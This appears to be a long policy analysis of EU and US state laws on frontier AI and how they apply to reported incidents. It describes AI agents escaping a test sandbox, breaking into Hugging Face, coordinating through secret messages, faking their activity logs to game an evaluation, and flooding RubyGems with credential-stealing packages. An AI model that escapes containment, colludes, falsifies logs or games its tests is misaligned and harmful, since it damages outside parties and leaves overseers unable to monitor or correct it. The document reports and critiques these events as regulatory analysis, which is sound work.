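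Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Pisonero Hernández's slightly earlier count of 40, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, covers everyone in the office who works on safety. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Around the start of enforcement, the American broadcaster WSOC-TV reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would still have fewer people than the chairs recommended.

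The office also had trouble getting access to models while it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It sought Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The safety unit has about one staff member for each of these companies.

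The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some. In October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

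That question arose from incidents during the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

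Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the Euronews story in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is a small example of the new powers letting the AI Office go beyond voluntary cooperation. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, an ordered mitigation or a withdrawal against any model provider, so its stronger powers remain untested.

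### Is the Code still voluntary?

A large company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but Meta must still meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. By refusing, it gave up an agreed way of showing that it meets them, and it must now persuade the Commission that its own way is adequate.

There is a good argument that this leaves companies little choice. The Act's wording is general, and the Commission, which judges the alternatives, has already endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply. The AI Office also chairs the taskforce in which signatories work out how to apply the Code. Mätzler reads the August requests as a sign that the Office expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in some other way. If that is right, the Code is becoming the standard for judging even the companies that rejected it.

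The Code is probably best understood as close to compulsory in its main headings but voluntary in its details. Fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. If a signatory reported a cyberattack on day seven instead of day five, it would have broken its promise, but the Commission would still need to show that it had breached the legal duty to report without undue delay. The same applies to the promise to halt development when risks are unacceptable. That promise may follow from the Act's duty to mitigate risks that stem from development, or it may be one of the commitments that Meta complained go beyond the Act. No court has decided.

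It is hard to compare what Meta does with what the signatories do, because most of the evidence is in reports to the AI Office that outsiders don't see in full. The training-data summaries are public, though, and every provider must publish one whether or not it signed the Code. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that many more providers had published theirs as enforcement began, a year after the duty took effect. This suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded some companies that the duty alone had not. The lab estimated that about 20 models still lacked a summary, not counting older models, which have until 2027.

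## State laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's rules for frontier models, so the main binding duties on American developers come from three states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Large parts of the three laws match word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them together a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as nationwide.

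All three laws are milder than the bills that came before them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it, and to hire outside auditors every year. New York's original act banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amendment dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90% before the law took effect. Some summaries still confuse the two versions. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York thresholds of 100 people harmed and $100 million in computing costs, but the amended text contains neither.

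### One template, with differences

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

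The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, and it would not cover a model that wrongly rejected a million job applicants, a kind of harm that the EU's risk classes address.

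| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same | Same |
| Report before or at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same |
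| Confidential summary of risk from internal use | Large developers, every three months or on a reasonable schedule they set | Large developers, every three months or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
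| Annual outside audit | No | No | Large developers |
| Registration | No | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

In its release report, a smaller frontier developer need only give details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

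The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the administrative costs. This registration requirement is a weak form of licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. None of the three laws lets a state block a release because the model is dangerous, whereas the EU's AI Office can.

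The whistleblower rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities without retaliation. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's channel as an advance on California's law.

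The main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with revenue of $400 million, must still publish the basic report and tell the state about critical incidents, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so.

### A standard the company writes for itself

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. New York requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", a phrase that is not in California's law.

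The states don't set an acceptable level of risk, choose the tests or prescribe any safeguard. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, as long as the company monitors its users. The company would be following its framework if it released the model and monitored users, but it would break the law if it skipped the monitoring it had promised.

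Holding companies to their published frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A commitment to four weeks of outside testing before every release is easier to break, and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken, than a commitment to test "as appropriate." Publication discourages vague commitments because critics can read the frameworks too. The EU's Code of Practice also discourages them by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them is that the attorney general can now sue if they violate their frameworks.

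A company can also change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no waiting period before a change takes effect, so the company could apparently act on looser rules for up to a month before the public sees them. During that time, it would still have to avoid misleading statements about its compliance.

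### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over one of these frameworks arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

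OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and was relying on proxies.

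Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure the new one lacked that ability.

OpenAI's timing weakens its position, because a clarification issued with the product is poor evidence of what the framework meant before the release. Its good faith might not settle the matter either. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

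OpenAI could easily have avoided the alleged violation by amending the framework and publishing a justification before releasing the same model with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint produced no official interpretation of the law at the time. (California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 was over a different event, the attack on Hugging Face.) Even a finding against OpenAI might have cost it little. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI. The total would depend on how many violations a court found, and SB 53 doesn't define what counts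 as one.

### Illinois's outside audit

California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. Both states require the framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a policy the company describes for itself, not a duty to have an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

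The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

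The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too, so the regulator might never see some of the evidence the auditor saw.

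The audit covers the framework, the release reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. It doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the act. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the company's limits are safe, so a company that follows a weak framework can still pass.

An audit would still have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal documents would have had to decide whether the missing safeguards were a deviation, and the company would have had to publish at least a redacted answer. But that answer might have come a year after the release.

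There may also be too few auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool at first, because traditional auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further than Illinois by having independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of large developers' models every four months, in addition to checks on the developers' paperwork. Anthropic and other large technology companies disagree about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

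A federal standard could eventually replace some of these state requirements. California and New York can let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Illinois would accept one in place of its whole act, but only if it required audits at least as strict as Illinois's own.

### How the 10^26 threshold weakens

Every duty so far applies only if someone has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. All three statutes fix that number, but the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

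Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They used the scale to study how much less computation newer models need for the same capability, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 6^*t* operations after *t* years:

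- after one year, about 1.7 × 10^25
- after two years, about 2.8 × 10^24

A capability that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly fifteen months. By January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty begins, it would need only about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. A developer could then repeat the work more than fifty times before using 10^26 operations in total.

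The sixfold figure is uncertain. An alternative check in the paper's appendix, which Ho and colleagues call unreliable, gave yearly gains of twofold to 400-fold. The figure is also an average, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly. But even at twofold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years.

Leading models can stay above the threshold even as training becomes more efficient, because a company can train a stronger model with the same computation as before. The threshold would then exclude only the models of companies that are catching up. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26, which suggests that the threshold also excludes some of the leaders' models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes the company as adding that many "used considerably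 less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic is counting roughly the same computation as the states.

The count may have another gap. The statutes include computation for the original training run and later modifications, but don't mention computation used to run a large model to produce training examples for a small one. The small model could learn much of what the large one can do while staying well under the threshold.

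### What follows the developer and what follows the model

Nearly all the duties apply only if the company is a frontier developer and the particular model is a frontier model. The framework, release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports have to cover only the company's frontier models, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is limited in the same way. Illinois's audit examines the company as a whole, but mostly for compliance with these same duties.

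If Anthropic has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer, but California does not require it to publish a release report for a Claude model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, though it may do so voluntarily. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models.

California's whistleblower chapter is the main exception. It applies to frontier developers but covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model, regardless of how much computation went into it. An employee who assesses such risks could warn the attorney general about the 9 × 10^25-operation model with legal protection. Illinois's protection is narrower because the state defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models.

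Suppose the invented Fresno laboratory had revenue of $600 million last year and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its large model. During the nine months when only its engineers use the model, the laboratory must follow its framework and send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. These duties apply before the EU's full model report is due. Selling access in France would require a release report under California law, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, without specifying where. New York's law would apply only if the laboratory developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in that state.

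The laboratory's small model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, needs no release report even though its weights are public. If the laboratory's revenue were $400 million, it would also not have to follow a framework or send internal-use summaries for the large model. A competitor that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under any of the three laws, however capable its models were.

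### Replacing the number

The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

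A lower threshold would catch more models, including many that pose little danger. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter had a similar worry about their own threshold. A lower threshold would also become outdated in the same way as the current one.

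Measuring ability directly would avoid that problem but create others. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers one such measure, pretraining loss, as a basis for voluntary limits on the pace of development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

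SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, uses a spending threshold instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months and had trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. The bill would cap the share of computing power that these developers could devote to frontier research, and make them wait after finishing a model before using it to automate further research.

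That delay would govern internal deployment directly, whereas SB 53 requires summaries. The spending test would also still cover a rich company that trained its models efficiently, if one of them had exceeded 10^25 operations. It would not cover a company that reached the same capability by spending $100 million.

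## A test of the laws: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI had not released the most capable model involved. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were both in force, so the attack is a good test of whether these laws apply to a frontier model before release. According to state officials, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The AI Act probably did, but mainly because OpenAI happened to release one of the models during the incident.

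### What happened

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. According to the company's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software. They reached the internet through that service and broke into Hugging Face, reasoning that it might store the answers to their test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

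Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack to its own test, which it disclosed on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to LawAI's legal analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the model mainly responsible was a more capable internal one that OpenAI says it did not intend to release.

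OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, which differs a little from OpenAI's explanation.

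The investigators looked at only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but because of these limits it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier.

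### Why California did not require a report

SB 53's duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services covers four kinds of incident, each with its own conditions.

| Critical safety incident | Conditions | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or changing or copying them | Death or bodily injury results | Nobody was hurt |
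| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An autonomous cyberattack, but with no known harm near this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked their logs, but whether this met the conditions is arguable |

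The physical injury requirement excludes most of the attack. Hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company, which is loss of control in any ordinary sense. OpenAI would have had to report the escape if it had injured one person. A foreign government could also steal a frontier model's parameters without triggering a report, as long as the theft injured nobody.

Deception is the only one of the four categories that doesn't require harm. It is also the only one that excludes some evaluations, and the exclusion covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so the faked logs could still count if they showed materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

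There are reasonable arguments on both sides of that question. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models escaping their developer's control, and the agents did both. But they were trying to do well on a test and caused limited damage. LawAI argues that a developer can't make this judgment with confidence, which is a good reason not to base a reporting duty on it.

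State officials did not consider the case borderline. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings, the best public evidence of deception, in late August. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

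All four kinds of incident also require a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and there is no public data on whether the internal model exceeded that threshold. If it didn't, OpenAI might not have had to report that model's actions even if they had killed someone.

The state would also have learned little from a report. A developer only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it counts as critical, whether internal use played a part, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up, and the public sees only an annual summary of all reports. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were limited, but they were more detailed than the law would have required.

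SB 53's other duties did cover OpenAI's internal work. One of them requires confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but the company only has to summarize the assessments it chooses to carry out. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties had not yet taken effect.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode said, more modestly, that it would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and preventive measures. It is hard to know whether either of these would have stopped the attack. A yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July, although the bill would also have required protective measures before training. Governor Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated.

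### Why the EU rules probably required one

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but it is not obvious that this was one.

The difficulty arises because lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of serious incidents for AI systems and did not adapt it when they later added the rules for general-purpose models. The definition does not mention cyberattacks. Of the harms it lists, only serious harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack.

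The European Commission's guidelines get around this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment. LawAI argues from the second example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches that a model helped cause.

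This reading is persuasive, since the Code already requires companies to assess the risk that their models will carry out cyberattacks, and it would be strange if they didn't have to report an actual attack to the regulator. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

OpenAI has not reported every such incident. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. Another may be the lack of penalties, since the Commission could not yet enforce the duty when these incidents happened.

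### Models that never reach the market

Even a broad definition of "serious incident" only helps if the AI Act applies to the model involved. The Act covers providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose *models* the same provision mentions only placing on the market. This wording and the Act's exclusion for research and testing before that point let a developer argue that the Act doesn't apply at all to a model it tests but never releases.

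If a model is intended for release, however, its provider's duties already apply during development, although some lawyers think the authorities can enforce them only once the model is on the market. LawAI therefore reasons that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act. It adds that OpenAI then had to include the internal model in its report, because a report that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

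Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has made the most detailed case that the Act also covers models companies keep to themselves. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the argument, and the full memorandum is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. It sets out four readings of the Act that could cover internal deployment. Suppose a Californian company also has an office in Paris:

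1. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The company would do this by giving its Paris staff access to an internal system.
2. "Placing on the market" means making something available for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Use in the company's own business could count as commercial, even if the company sells nothing.
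3. The Act covers deployers based in the Union, wherever the system comes from. The Paris staff would be using the system professionally, so they or the company could count as a deployer.
4. The Act covers foreign providers and deployers if a system's output is used in the Union. An internal system in California might design experiments that the Paris office then runs.

These readings are about systems, but they can also cover models. According to one of the Act's recitals, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is on the market or in service. A company that wants a model to do useful internal work will usually give it tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system.

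The Commission's guidelines support the second reading, because their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include using it for "internal processes". But the recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a model that summarizes meeting notes, but probably not one that writes much of the code for a company's next product. Pistillo concedes that the second reading stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service".

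Apollo Research also interprets the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research aimed at a product. Under this reading, a model built only to study how models work internally would be exempt, but one that helps a company develop its next commercial model would not. The Commission could still choose a broader definition.

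Apollo Research makes a strong case that the Act covers internal deployment, but that case may not extend to the Hugging Face attack. The four readings apply to a system that someone is already using, and the memorandum accepts that testing before any deployment is outside the Act. The internal model's status could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's staff were also using it for ordinary work and whether any of that work or its results reached Europe, though neither fact affected the danger to Hugging Face.

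LawAI suggests requiring reports on models used only internally whenever they have a substantial foreseeable effect in the EU, for example because an agent acted there. It is unsure whether the current Act allows this. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. This could encourage companies to disclose doubtful cases, but it might also let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting promptly.

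### The gaps that researchers had already found

Six months before the attack, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law treat internal deployment.

One gap is unclear scope. The EU's rules are unclear on unreleased models, and the states don't define "extensive" internal use. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar problem. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company could use a model internally for years without complying and not violate the ban.

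Laws also check models at fixed points, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily throughout February and gives new tools. Each change may look minor, but by March the system could be much more capable than the one the company assessed. The company might also have split it into several versions. The EU's Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company judges what is material. California's quarterly summaries are slow compared with the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

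The last gap is that regulators can't easily find out what a company uses internally. For a model that never reaches the market, the EU mainly gets the company's general safety framework instead of a detailed model report. Incident reports are supposed to help, though Kwon and Casper warned that these reports "capture failures but not the ongoing operations that precede them".

That warning was too optimistic about California, where the reporting duty did not cover the failure either. Kwon and Casper also expected the EU's incident reporting to work even for a model that a company never releases, which LawAI considers much less certain. They mainly worried that companies would know things regulators didn't, but OpenAI says it did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, so a duty to share information would not have been enough during the attack.

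### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI under two general laws on 16 November 2026. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Neither law depends on a compute threshold or a product's release, so both can apply to internal testing.

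The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only these two laws, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is "unlawful". Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, failing to follow them would also breach SB 53. But he can argue that OpenAI's practices were unfair or misleading without relying on SB 53.

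Bonta's main allegation is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The company had said it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He alleges that it deliberately removed protections during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

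According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Still, the state learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents by asking, after SB 53's reporting requirement had not produced a report even on the publicly known attack.

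Bonta says the company then refused to provide details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) features the accusation of obstruction prominently. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

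Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed agents gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. Those incidents don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were misleading.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who received one, as a violation.

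The court order could matter more than the money because a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests unreleased models, whereas SB 53 lets the company choose its own. But the suit came four months after the attack, it concerns one developer, and the court has not yet ruled on the claims. The claim that OpenAI misled the public also depends on what the company had promised. A company that had said nothing about monitoring or sandboxes would be harder to sue for deception, though it could still be creating a public nuisance.

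Criminal law is a less certain option. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did the same thing would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case when a company's agents break into other systems, but courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

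### Proposals to change SB 53

Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. The company has also called for common global standards for reporting incidents.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to SB 53, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The order does not change the law, and the original definition still applied as of early December 2026.

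LawAI recommends making certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm. These would include an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model getting around its developer's controls, and unauthorized access to unreleased parameters. The Hugging Face attack would qualify under the first two. Companies would find these events easier to identify than "materially increased catastrophic risk". A frontier developer would have to report them for any of its general models, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

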